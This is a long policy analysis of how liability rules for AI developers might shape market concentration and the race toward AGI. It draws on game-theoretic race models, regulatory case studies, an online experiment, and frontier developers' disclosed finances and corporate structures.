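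Developers can pass liability on more directly through contracts. A disclaimer stops a customer from suing the developer, but it doesn't bind outsiders who never signed it. The developer needs an indemnity to cover outsiders' claims, which is a promise by the customer to reimburse it for whatever it has to pay. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) accuses frontier developers of using contracts to push responsibility onto smaller companies that can hardly test or repair the underlying model. Its model bill would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes and void any contract that forces others to indemnify them, though developers could still pass on some of the cost by raising their fees.

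Size could matter even among developers under the same rule. A developer whose model is in high demand can insist that a small business indemnify it, but a start-up selling to a large hospital chain probably can't. A large developer could also win customers by promising to cover their losses, while a start-up might struggle to make that promise believable. Hyperdimensional notes that cloud computing companies routinely make such promises for low-risk uses, often out of their own funds.

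### Market structure after other uniform rules

There is little direct evidence on how AI liability affects market structure, but economists have studied other rules that applied to whole industries. Pashigian's *The Effect of Environmental Regulation on Optimal Plant Size and Factor Shares* (1984) examines American factories after Congress tightened air pollution law in 1970 and water pollution law in 1972. His plainer account of the research, *How Large and Small Plants Fare under Environmental Regulation*, compares the 20 manufacturing industries that spent most on pollution control, relative to output, with the 20 that spent least and with a wider sample of 220.

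Between 1972 and 1977, the number of plants in the high-spending industries fell by 5.9 percent, although output there grew faster than elsewhere. Output per plant roughly doubled, compared with a rise of 55 percent in the wider sample. Small plants' share of the market fell from 30.2 to 25 percent in the high-spending industries and rose in the low-spending ones. Pashigian also ran a regression that allowed for energy prices, market growth and workplace safety rules, and estimated that small plants would have had about 32 percent of the market in 1977 without environmental regulation.

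Pollution rules differ from liability in two ways that limit the comparison. A factory has to buy the required equipment whether or not its smoke would have hurt anyone, while a developer pays damages only after a harm. Pashigian's results are therefore more relevant to the compliance costs that Lyons describes than to damages. The pollution rules were also unequal, since some were stricter for new plants than for existing ones, which by itself protects incumbents.

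Later data also cast doubt on the idea that pollution control cost small plants more. Becker, Pasurka and Shadbegian (2013), in *Do Environmental Regulations Disproportionately Affect Small Businesses?*, used 321,526 yearly records of individual plants between 1974 and 2005. Larger plants, and plants owned by larger firms, spent more per dollar of output on running pollution controls. About half of the plants with fewer than 50 employees reported no such spending, compared with 5 percent of those with 1,000 or more. The study measures the combined effect of lighter rules for small businesses, differences in enforcement and the cost of compliance, so many small plants may have spent little because inspectors left them alone. Pashigian could still be right about market shares, because a survey of working plants misses those that closed or never opened.

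Evidence on new plants fits the fixed-cost argument better. Becker and Henderson (1999), in *Costs of Air Quality Regulation*, found that heavily regulated plants start out much larger than others, and inferred that getting permits to expand involves substantial fixed costs. *Environmental regulation and firm size* examines applications to set up polluting businesses in five Indian states. When a reform cut the regulatory burden from high to intermediate, smaller firms entered, but cutting it from intermediate to low made no difference. A moderate burden may therefore do little to keep small firms out.

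The European Union's privacy law, the GDPR, is a closer parallel because it raised companies' legal liability, with fines of up to 4 percent of global revenue, as well as their operating costs. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, tracked 27,303 popular websites and the outside vendors that supplied them with advertising, visitor statistics and other services. They scanned the sites just before enforcement began in May 2018 and 13 more times by early December.

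One week after the deadline, the average number of vendors per site had fallen by about 15 percent, from 14.5 to 12.4. The vendors' market also became more concentrated, with a standard index of concentration rising 17 percent, from 146 to 171. The index is the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares, and a monopoly scores 10,000. The rise was entirely due to Google and Facebook, since the index fell slightly among the remaining vendors. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competing one, and then dropped one of them, kept Google's 98.9 percent of the time.

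By the end of the year, overall concentration was back to its old level, but the advertising market was still 6.3 percent more concentrated than before. These long-run figures are less reliable than those for the first week, because websites had been adding vendors for years and Johnson and colleagues had no clean control group to show what would have happened without the law. Regulators also fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have relaxed once they saw little enforcement. Courts that regularly awarded damages against AI developers might have a more lasting effect.

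Small vendors in this case lost business because of their customers' choices, whatever their own legal bills were. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a website may prefer a large vendor because it offers a better product or seems more likely to comply with the law, which lowers the website's own legal risk. A hospital choosing an AI model could likewise pick a well-known developer in case something goes wrong. It would have less reason to do so if the law made the developer alone responsible for the model's failures and the hospital trusted even a small developer to pay damages.

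## The case that liability does not slow a race for a dominant position

In the examples so far, developers have competed for a commercial prize. Some people who worry about AI races think the prize could be much larger, because the first country or company to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as capable as people at all mental work, might gain a lasting military and economic advantage. Damages could look small next to that advantage, and a large enough catastrophe might leave no court to award them.

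Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, drafted in 2025 and revised in May 2026, models this worry mathematically. Tan mainly has the United States and China in mind, but the same algebra applies to two companies.

### Why a shared catastrophe drops out of the decision

Two identical players can each deploy an AGI system, at a cost of *I*. With probability *π* the system works as intended and is worth *V*. The player that deployed it (the leader) keeps most of this value, and the other (the follower) gets a share *S*. With probability 1 − *π* the system causes a catastrophe that costs each player *D*, whoever deployed it. The expected payoffs are:

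Leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

Follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

A player that expects its rival to deploy at any moment has to choose between these two. The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − *π*)*D*, is in both, so it makes no difference to the choice. The player prefers to lead as soon as *V* exceeds the preemption threshold:

*V* = *I* / [(1 − 2*S*)*π*]

Suppose *I* is 10, *π* is 0.8, *S* is zero (the winner takes everything) and *D* is 100. The threshold is then 12.5, and it would still be 12.5 if the catastrophe were ten times as bad.

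At 12.5, even the leader expects to lose by deploying. It expects to gain 10 from a working system, but it spends 10 on deployment and loses another 20 to the risk of catastrophe. It deploys anyway because it would also expect to lose 20 as the follower. Considered on its own, deployment breaks even for the leader only at [*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*] / [(1 − *S*)*π*], or 37.5. The social optimum is higher still, at [*I* + 2(1 − *π*)*D*] / *π*, or 62.5, because it counts the loss to both players. Even this leaves out harm to anyone else.

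Tan calls the range between the preemption and break-even thresholds the "suicide region", and finds that it widens as the catastrophe gets worse. Tan's formula for the region's size subtracts the larger threshold from the smaller, which reverses the sign. With the sign corrected, the region is 25 wide in the example and would be 50 wide if *D* doubled to 200, so the finding still holds.

The danger can even make a player move faster if it trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. Suppose it thinks its own system has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 percent. It then expects to lose 30 instead of 20 if the rival goes first, and its preemption threshold falls from 12.5 to zero. Tan attributes this reasoning to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and to Elon Musk, both of whom have justified joining the race by pointing to less careful competitors.

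*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model of many firms. In the model, firms race when the number of competitors exceeds a critical level, even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

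### What changes when only the deployer pays

A damages award differs from the catastrophe in these models because the follower doesn't pay it. Let *J* be the sum that the leader owes if its system causes a catastrophe. The leader's payoff becomes:

(1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)(*D* + *J*) − *I*

The follower's payoff stays the same. *D* still cancels when the player compares the two, but *J* does not, and the preemption threshold rises to:

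*V* = [*I* + (1 − *π*)*J*] / [(1 − 2*S*)*π*]

In the example, a liability of 50 doubles the threshold from 12.5 to 25, and a liability of 200 raises it to 62.5. To reach the social optimum when the winner takes everything, (1 − *π*)*J* must equal 2(1 − *π*)*D*, so the liability *J* must be twice the shared loss *D*. The liability must cover both players' losses because a racing player ignores its own loss as well as its rival's.

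Tan's model is therefore better evidence for liability than for the claim that nothing a court does could slow a race. It also supports an equal rule, since the threshold rises for whichever player deploys. If the law made only one player liable for 50, that player would wait until the system was worth 25, while its rival would have a reason to deploy from 12.5 and could always deploy first. But because the two players are identical, the model can't show whether a developer that started ahead would stay ahead.

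The paper is inconsistent about when the leader pays. In the text, developers set money aside in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without independent safety certification, even if nothing goes wrong. In the equation, they pay only if the system turns out to be misaligned, which has a 20 percent chance in the example. A certain penalty of the same size is much stronger, so a forfeit of 40 would raise the threshold to 62.5, as much as a liability of 200 with a 20 percent chance of falling due. But a developer could avoid the forfeit by getting certified, so it resembles a fine for skipping an inspection more than liability for harm.

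Tan concedes that nobody could set aside twice the cost of global ruin, and that a leader might willingly forfeit a large sum in return for dominance. He expects liability to work best against severe but survivable disasters. He also argues that developers can't tell in advance whether a misaligned system would cause a survivable disaster or an existential one, so the threat of paying for the first should make them more careful about both.

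### If the rival might hold back

The risk of catastrophe cancels out only because a player that waits expects its rival to deploy instead. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, also considers what happens if neither side builds. If a player trusts its rival to pause, then pausing too means no new system and no catastrophe. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, building is the worse choice in this case once the chance of catastrophe exceeds 10 percent. Each side then prefers to do what it expects the other to do, whether that is pausing or racing. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate.

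By the same reasoning, a player in Tan's example that trusts its rival to hold back deploys only above the break-even threshold of 37.5. Between 12.5 and 37.5, a race and mutual restraint are both stable. The table shows that liability makes the race start later and restraint last longer.

| Liability of the deployer | Deploys above this value if it expects a race | Deploys above this value if it trusts its rival to wait |
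|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 100 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| 200 | 62.5 | 87.5 |

If the players trust each other, a liability of 100, equal to one player's loss, is enough to reach the social optimum of 62.5. A player that isn't racing already counts its own loss, so liability only has to make it count its rival's loss too. A liability of 200 would make such a player wait too long.

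Restraint is also possible in the more dynamic model of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), where two firms can speed up or slow down at any time and can see each other's progress. Safety research advances steadily in the background at a fraction *g* of the firms' top speed. Whenever the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm that slows down can race again if its rival doesn't follow, so it loses less by holding back than a player in Tan's model, who decides only once whether to deploy.

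The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is. Let *α* be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, *β* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and *λ* the disaster rate that racing involves. If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms can't sustain a safe pace. If *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, a strategy of restraint is an equilibrium, but racing at full speed regardless of the rival is not. Between these boundaries, either outcome is possible. With *g* at 0.5, *α* at 2 and *β* at 1, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1.

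Fudenberg and Koh don't model liability, but they note that firms which bore some of society's losses would find it easier to keep to a safe pace. Liability could therefore make restraint possible, although firms in the middle range may still race if each expects the other to. Restraint may also break down if a firm can hide its progress until it releases a model, because it can then build a lead before its rival responds.

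### How much of the race liability could remove

The three developers in Gan's model race as hard as they do for two reasons. Arriving earlier improves a developer's chance of winning the prize, and each developer ignores the danger its research adds for the other two. Gan removes these reasons one at a time.

If each developer counts all the danger its own research adds but still competes for the prize, research falls from 50 to 3.1 percent of computing power and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 33 percent. A common rule on speed lowers the chance to 6 percent, so this change alone achieves 42 of the rule's 69 percentage points of reduction. If the prize no longer depends on speed but developers still ignore the danger to their rivals, the chance falls to 12 percent. Either change achieves most of the reduction because ignoring the danger to rivals and competing for the prize reinforce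 each other. For a developer that counts only a third of the danger, every benefit of speed, including a better chance at the prize, weighs three times as much relative to the danger.

| What developers take into account | Chance of catastrophe, high-risk case | Chance of catastrophe, low-risk case |
|---|---|---|
| Own share of the danger, and the prize | 75% | 25% |
| All the danger their research adds, and the prize | 33% | about 8% |
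| Own share of the danger, no prize for speed | 12% | about 10% |
| Common rule on speed | 6% | 4% |

In the low-risk case, counting all the danger achieves about 80 percent of the common rule's reduction, compared with 61 percent in the high-risk case. The contest for the prize matters less in the low-risk case, partly because Gan assumes a weaker contest there. When the danger is smaller, a weaker contest is enough to make developers race at the same speed.

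Counting all the danger is the closest equivalent to liability in this model, but the danger includes only the developers' own losses. A catastrophe destroys the value of all three companies and the prize they are competing for. The model leaves out harm to the public, which most damages would compensate.

The model gives a rough estimate of how much larger the charge would need to be. In the high-risk case, a racing developer accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard (the monthly risks added up) by about 8.3 percentage points, while 0.25 points is enough under a common rule. If the developer also had to pay for the other two developers' losses, its threshold would fall by a factor of three, to about 2.75 points. The threshold would have to fall by a factor of 33 to reach 0.25, so each developer would have to pay about 11 times the combined losses of all three.

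If the harm to the public were ten times those losses, a developer that expected to pay for all the harm it caused would slow to roughly the common rule's pace, even while still racing for the dominant position. A catastrophe could easily do that much harm, but in this model it also wipes out the companies, leaving them nothing to pay with.

Gan also tests a rule that makes every developer spend a larger share of its computing power on safety. Developers respond by racing faster:

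| Required safety share | Share put into research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% |
| 10% | 59% | 67.5% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% |

At a safety share of 25 percent, developers put all their remaining computing power into research and leave none for customers. If they kept that safety share but followed a common rule on speed, the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1 percent. Gan finds the same pattern when safety research becomes a quarter more productive. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 63 percent if developers kept their old pace, but it falls only to 66 percent because they speed up.

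These results count against rules that require safety spending but don't limit speed. Liability is somewhat better because a developer also pays for the extra harm caused by rushing. But safer systems would make speeding up less risky for a liable developer, so it would probably speed up and lose some of the safety benefit too.

### What people did in a race with a private penalty

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports an experiment on how people respond when racing puts their own winnings at risk. The researchers recruited people online and paired them as rival technology companies. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. After five rounds, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player in front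 at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them.

Only the winner (or both players, if they tied) then risked losing everything they had earned in the race. The risk rose with their share of unsafe choices, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The penalty resembles a damages award that can take everything a company has but no more.

The table shows how this penalty changed a player's expected points over nine rounds, the average length of a race, if both players make the same choice throughout.

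| Maximum risk | Safe against safe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Unsafe against unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

At a maximum risk of 10 percent, always choosing unsafe development has the higher payoff whatever the rival does. At 60 or 90 percent, safe development has the higher payoff against a safe rival, but unsafe development still does against an unsafe one. The larger penalties therefore turn the race into something close to a stag hunt.

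People raced a little less when the penalty was larger. From the second round on, the 338 participants in the main analysis chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. The 10 percent group differed from the other two by 0.34 and 0.32 standard deviations, which is small to moderate. The 60 and 90 percent groups, which the researchers had planned in advance to compare, differed by only 0.03 standard deviations.

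The drop from 64 to 56 percent may not be entirely due to the penalty. The researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing the earlier results and ran the three groups at different times. South Africans made up 69 percent of the 10 percent group but only 23 percent of the 60 percent group.

Despite the paper's title, the experiment doesn't establish that falling behind mattered more than the level of risk. The clearest pattern in the main regressions was that players copied their rivals. In one version, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just made one. The effect of race position depended on the analysis. In the simpler regressions, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose unsafe development. In the fuller ones, players who were behind were more likely to do so if both players had just chosen safe development, but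 this was statistically significant in only one of two versions.

If people copy their rivals, a penalty that makes some players more careful could make the rest more careful too, which would favour a rule that covers everyone. But these findings are only correlations, and the stakes were small. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran the same game with seven AI models. The models followed very different strategies, and some changed their choices when the researchers presented the same rules differently, so such simulations can't yet replace experiments with people.

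### When the prize is worth more than any judgment

In Tan's winner-take-all model, liability stops a racing developer from deploying only if (1 − *π*)*J* is at least *πV* − *I*. Suppose a court could collect at most 200 from either developer. Each would then deploy any system worth more than 62.5. Each would deploy a system worth 100, even though the judgment is twice the prize, because it has an 80 percent chance of getting the prize and only a 20 percent chance of having to pay. To deter deployment when the prize is 1,000, the judgment would have to be at least 3,950. If the chance of a catastrophe were 50 percent, a judgment slightly smaller than the prize would be enough.

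The sceptics are right that liability won't slow a race when second place is worth nothing, the system will probably work, and the prize is large compared with what a developer can pay. Equal liability wouldn't change the ranking in such a race, but it wouldn't make anyone safer. Raising the damages further would make no difference, because the developer couldn't pay them.

A smaller judgment can still matter when a developer decides how long to test a product, because the damages only have to outweigh the value of releasing it a month earlier. In the earlier two-developer model, the damages needed to make developers wait would fall from $178 billion to about $36 billion if the chance of an accident were 50 percent instead of 10 percent. Most releases on the way to AGI are probably more like decisions about testing time than a single bid for dominance, so liability could slow parts of the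 race even if it couldn't stop the last step.

Liability also has more effect if the follower gets a share. In Tan's example, a follower's share of 25 percent raises the preemption threshold from 12.5 to 25 without liability, and adding a liability of 50 raises it further to 50. With a share of 40 percent, the threshold reaches the social optimum of 62.5 without liability. Tan assumes a share close to zero because he expects AGI to give its first owner overwhelming superiority. If customers could switch to a rival's system a few months later, the follower's share would be larger, and a judgment that a developer could pay would delay deployment by more.

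## Whether developers have equally much to lose in a judgment

The two-developer model assumed that either developer could pay $500 billion in damages. If one of them can't, they stand to lose different amounts under the same rule, so they no longer have the same reason to wait.

### Harm that exceeds a firm's assets

Someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm can lose only the $30,000. Shavell (1986) points out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that such a person treats the accident as if it did only $30,000 of harm. Companies have the same incentive. In his example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of harm, because $100 million is the most it can lose. It may also spend too little on safety after building the plant.

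If a firm's assets *y* are smaller than the harm *h*, it minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*y* instead of *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, the sum of its spending on care and the expected harm. Each dollar of care then saves the firm less than it saves the victims, so the firm stops too soon. (Lawmakers can require minimum assets or insurance, remedies that Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, analyses.)

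Suppose an accident would do $200 million of harm and has a 4 percent chance of happening, and each $1.4 million of testing halves that chance. The total cost to society is lowest if the developer spends $2.8 million on testing, which lowers the chance to 1 percent. Under strict liability, a developer with $200 million in assets spends the full $2.8 million. One with $100 million stops after $1.4 million, and one with $50 million doesn't test at all.

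Negligence holds up better. The table assumes that courts set the required testing at $2.8 million.

| Developer's assets | Chance of an accident under strict liability | Chance of an accident under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million | 1% | 1% |
| $100 million | 2% | 1% |
| $75 million | 2.7% | 1% |
| $60 million | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| $50 million | 4% | 4% |

For a developer with $100 million, the last $1.4 million of testing lowers the chance of an accident from 2 to 1 percent. Under strict liability, this cuts expected damages from $2 million to $1 million, which isn't worth $1.4 million. Under negligence, the same testing meets the legal standard, so the developer owes nothing even if an accident happens and avoids the whole $2 million in expected damages. Strict liability therefore starts to lose its effect as soon as assets fall below $200 million, while negligence keeps its full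 effect down to about $74 million. Below that, the developer ignores the legal standard and tests as little as it would under strict liability.

Shavell treats care as effort that doesn't use up the firm's money. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, finds that strict liability leads to more care than negligence if care costs money. Testing costs money, but a large developer spends little on it compared with what it owns, so this correction probably matters more for start-ups.

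### Two developers with unequal assets

In the two-developer model, developer A starts six months ahead of B. Suppose both are strictly liable, an accident would do $500 billion of harm, and A can pay all of it but B can pay only $250 billion. A then waits 9.8 months and B waits 2.9, so B goes from six months behind to about one month ahead, and A's chance of winning falls from 61 to 48 percent. B's system also has a 7.5 percent chance of causing an accident, twice the 3.75 percent chance for A's.

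The earlier formula for a developer's delay, *s*, shows how much inequality it takes to change the order. Only the sum a developer can lose, *L*, now differs between the two, so subtracting B's delay from A's leaves

*s*_A − *s*_B = (1/*β*) · ln(*L*_A/*L*_B)

B releases first if A's lead is shorter than the extra time A waits. At a *β* of 0.1 per month, a developer with twice as much to lose waits 6.9 months longer, and one with 1.5 times as much waits 4.1 months longer. With a six-month lead, A stays ahead only if B can lose at least 55 percent of what A can. If safety work reduced risk twice as fast, a developer with twice as much to lose would wait 3.5 months longer, and A would stay ahead.

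The formula holds only while both developers wait. If B has less than about $183 billion to lose, it doesn't wait, and making it poorer changes nothing. A then waits about 10 months, so at these numbers a lead of more than 10 months is safe however poor B is.

If the leader has less to lose, its lead grows. If A, the leader, has $250 billion to lose and B has $500 billion, A waits 5.1 months and B waits 12.1, so A finishes almost 13 months ahead and has a 73 percent chance of winning. Limited assets help whichever developer has less to lose, while critics of equal liability expect legal costs to favor the richer one. A small developer could pay proportionally more for lawyers and still gain on a rich rival, because it has less reason to wait.

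A negligence rule could prevent the flip. Suppose courts regard 10.3 months of safety work as reasonable care, which is what both developers would choose if both could pay. If A complies, B can expect $38.9 billion by complying too. B's best alternative, waiting only 2.9 months, would make it more likely to win the prize but leave it liable, and its expected payoff would fall to $33.9 billion. B therefore complies, and the order stays the same. B would keep complying as long as it had at least about $191 billion to lose, or 38 percent of what A could lose. But courts would have to find that a developer should have waited 10 months, and Weil doubts that they would consider such a question.

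### What the leading American developers own

Anthropic published its finances in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company has raised $141 billion, has $131 billion on hand, and has committed to spend about $800 billion on computing power. As the company became more valuable, so did its notes that convert into shares. Accounting rules count that increase as a loss, which is how the company could report an $80 billion loss for the first half of the year without running through its money.

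Among companies that aren't banks, only Google and Berkshire Hathaway had more cash than Anthropic at the end of June (Williams, *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, 2026). Meta and SpaceX therefore had less, even though SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, raised $75 billion on the stock market that month (Newcomer and Dotan, 2026). Google was also planning to raise $80 billion for AI (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026).

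The latest comparable valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI come from private fundraising. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI*, 2026) and OpenAI at $852 billion (Field, *Anthropic has officially filed to go public*, 2026). OpenAI is still private and publishes no full accounts. Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, make most of their money from advertising. In their annual results for 2025, Alphabet reported revenue of about $400 billion and Meta about $200 billion.

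| Developer | Owner | Cash | Size of the business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Independent | $131 billion | Valued at $965 billion; revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 |
| OpenAI | Independent, with several linked entities | No public accounts | Valued at $852 billion |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, through Google | More than Anthropic | Alphabet's revenue was about $400 billion in 2025 |
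| Meta | Itself | Less than Anthropic | Revenue of about $200 billion in 2025 |
| xAI | SpaceX | Less than Anthropic, after raising $75 billion in June 2026 | Includes SpaceX's rocket business |

A court can order a company to pay from its cash and sell its property. It can't directly take the company's market value, because the shares belong to the shareholders. But the company can sell new shares or borrow against its future profits, so its value after the accident is a rough ceiling on what it could raise. Revenue also helps it pay over several years if customers stay.

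Accident victims would have to share a bankrupt developer's assets with other creditors. Lenders with collateral usually collect first, and suppliers can claim for broken contracts. According to Williams, Anthropic has computing commitments to Amazon, Google, SpaceX's AI business, Broadcom and others. If an accident bankrupted Anthropic, two of its rivals could therefore compete with the victims for what was left. That would reduce the victims' compensation more than Anthropic's incentive to be careful, since its shareholders would lose everything either way.

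Insurance adds fairly little to these sums. Anthropic warns in the filing that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (quoted in Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It also says that even the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* puts OpenAI's cover for emerging AI risks at up to $300 million, though one person familiar with the policy said it was much lower.

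Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic's insurance didn't fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The company has also promised to cover some customers' losses without limit. Still, $1.5 billion is only about eight days of its third-quarter revenue. All five developers could probably pay damages of several billion dollars, so unequal assets shouldn't affect how carefully they guard against harms of that size.

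For a catastrophe that did trillions of dollars of harm, the developers' assets would matter. If Anthropic could lose $965 billion and OpenAI $852 billion, then by the formula Anthropic would wait just over a month longer. Alphabet's stock market value is several times either figure, and a company with four times as much to lose as its rival would wait 14 months longer. These differences depend heavily on the assumed *β*, but they suggest that unequal assets are less likely to change the order between Anthropic and OpenAI than between either of them and Google.

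### Whether a parent company is safe from the judgment

American law normally treats a subsidiary as separate from its parent company. If the subsidiary can't pay its debts, the parent loses what it invested but keeps its other property. Courts make exceptions, for instance when the parent itself caused the harm or used the subsidiary as a sham.

The Supreme Court drew this line for polluted land in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), holding that a parent company isn't liable as the operator of a polluted site just because it controls the subsidiary there. It is liable as the operator only if it ran the site itself. By analogy, SpaceX would face a greater risk of liability if its own managers decided when to release a model than if it left the decision to a separately run AI company. If it left the decision to that company, it might lose the company but keep its rocket business.

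This protection matters less for Google and Meta as they are now organised. Google sells its AI models and also runs its search engine, so a judgment against Google could be collected from search profits even if Alphabet were not liable. Meta develops AI inside the company that owns Facebook. The research firm PitchBook (2026) describes Anthropic as a single corporate entity and OpenAI as several. OpenAI's structure might make it harder to establish who owes what after an accident involving the company.

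But a developer can reorganise to reduce how much it has to lose. In the two-developer model, if a developer with $500 billion to lose moved its AI work into a subsidiary with $50 billion, and courts respected the separation, it would stop waiting altogether. It would be more likely to win, and it would keep the other $450 billion if its system caused a catastrophe. An equal liability rule that held only the subsidiary liable would therefore favour the developer whose corporate structure best shielded its assets.

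### A catastrophe that bankrupts everyone

One reply is that these differences don't matter for the worst accidents. No developer could pay for a catastrophe that caused $5 trillion in harm, so they would all go bankrupt and the law would affect them all equally.

This confuses the share of the harm that a developer can't pay with the amount it stands to lose. A developer with $500 billion loses $500 billion in such a catastrophe, and one with $250 billion loses $250 billion. The table compares the two developers at different levels of harm.

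| Harm from an accident | A can lose | B can lose | A waits | B waits | Who is ahead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $200 billion | $200 billion | 1.1 months | 1.1 months | A, by 6 months |
| $250 billion | $250 billion | $250 billion | 3.4 months | 3.4 months | A, by 6 months |
| $350 billion | $350 billion | $250 billion | 6.3 months | 3.0 months | A, by 2.6 months |
| $500 billion | $500 billion | $250 billion | 9.8 months | 2.9 months | B, by 0.9 months |
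| $5 trillion | $500 billion | $250 billion | 9.8 months | 2.9 months | B, by 0.9 months |

Both developers stand to lose the same amount from an accident that both can pay for. Their losses differ only when the harm exceeds what the poorer one owns, which is the opposite of the pattern described in the reply. Once the harm exceeds $500 billion, the prospect of a worse accident makes neither developer more careful, because each can lose only its own net worth.

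The reply is right only about a catastrophe that would destroy the developers or the courts, because in that case the threat of a judgment gives neither A nor B a reason to wait.

### What founders and investors stand to lose

A developer's potential loss in a judgment is better measured by the value of its shares than by its cash. Investors valued Anthropic at more than seven times its cash. If a judgment bankrupted the company, its shareholders would lose the full value of their shares, including the profits they expected in later years. By this measure, even a developer with almost no cash could have hundreds of billions of dollars to lose.

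This is largely correct, and it suggests that the amounts frontier developers could lose are more similar than their bank balances are. However, a catastrophe would destroy some of that value even without a lawsuit. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), Anthropic tells investors that a severe incident could damage customers' trust and bring regulatory costs as well as liability.

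Suppose a developer is worth $900 billion, and a catastrophe would drive away enough customers to cut that to $300 billion. Its owners would lose $600 billion even without liability, so they already have a good reason to be careful. Liability could cost them at most the remaining $300 billion. A rival with the same valuation but more loyal customers might still be worth $600 billion after a catastrophe, so liability could cost its owners up to twice as much.

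A high valuation also reflects the hope of winning the race. In the two-developer model, a developer's delay depends on the ratio of what it can lose, *L*, to the prize, *Π*. If investors become more optimistic about AI and both double, the developer waits no longer than before, because the greater loss from an accident is offset by the greater loss from arriving late. Much of the value of Google's search business, by contrast, doesn't depend on building the best model first. Alphabet could therefore lose a great deal in a judgment besides what it hopes to gain by hurrying, unlike a company whose value consists almost entirely of its prospects in AI.

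The people who control a developer may also have less at stake than its shareholders. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust elects a majority of the board, and the company describes the trustees as financially disinterested. Trustees without shares lose no money if the company goes bankrupt. They may still be careful because the trust exists to protect the company's public purpose, but the size of a judgment gives them little personal reason to be. Founders with most of their wealth in the company, by contrast, could lose most of what they own.

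### How firms in hazardous industries responded

The clearest evidence that limited losses lead to less care comes from the *Bestfoods* ruling, which made it harder to charge a parent company for cleaning up a bankrupt subsidiary's pollution. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) studies how American factories behaved after the ruling.

The average cleanup under the federal programme costs $43 million, but the government claimed $4.8 billion from the chemical company Lyondell, $3.6 billion from the mining company Asarco and $2.1 billion from the chemical company Chemtura. All three filed for bankruptcy, and the government recovered only a fraction of each claim.

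Before *Bestfoods*, federal appeals courts disagreed about when a parent company had to pay. Some held it liable if it controlled the subsidiary or could have. Others already used a narrower test like the one the Supreme Court adopted in *Bestfoods*. The ruling therefore gave new protection to the parents of factories in some parts of the country and changed little elsewhere. Akey and Appel compared the two groups, using records from 6,953 parent companies. They also accounted for differences between parents and between chemicals by comparing factories with the same owner and factories that used the same substances.

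Over the next five years, the factories whose parents had gained protection put 5 to 9 percent more toxic waste into the ground than the others. They also made 15 to 17 percent fewer changes to their production processes to reduce pollution, such as modifying equipment, but didn't cut back on cheaper measures, such as better record-keeping. Output and employment barely changed, so the extra pollution seems to have come from less care rather than more production.

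The increase was concentrated in subsidiaries that were less able to pay their debts, as Shavell's theory predicts, and among parents that were close to financial distress or already had environmental liabilities. Akey and Appel suggest that such companies may put short-term financial needs ahead of avoiding a bill that might arrive years later. An AI developer that is running out of money could make the same choice about safety testing, even if its last valuation was high.

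An increase of 5 to 9 percent is far smaller than the doubling of risk in the two-developer model. Inspectors still enforced other pollution rules, and a parent company's protection from liability matters only if its subsidiary can't pay. The factories also weren't racing for a single prize. The study is good evidence that a cap on losses reduces care, but it can't show how much the cap would change the ranking of competing AI developers.

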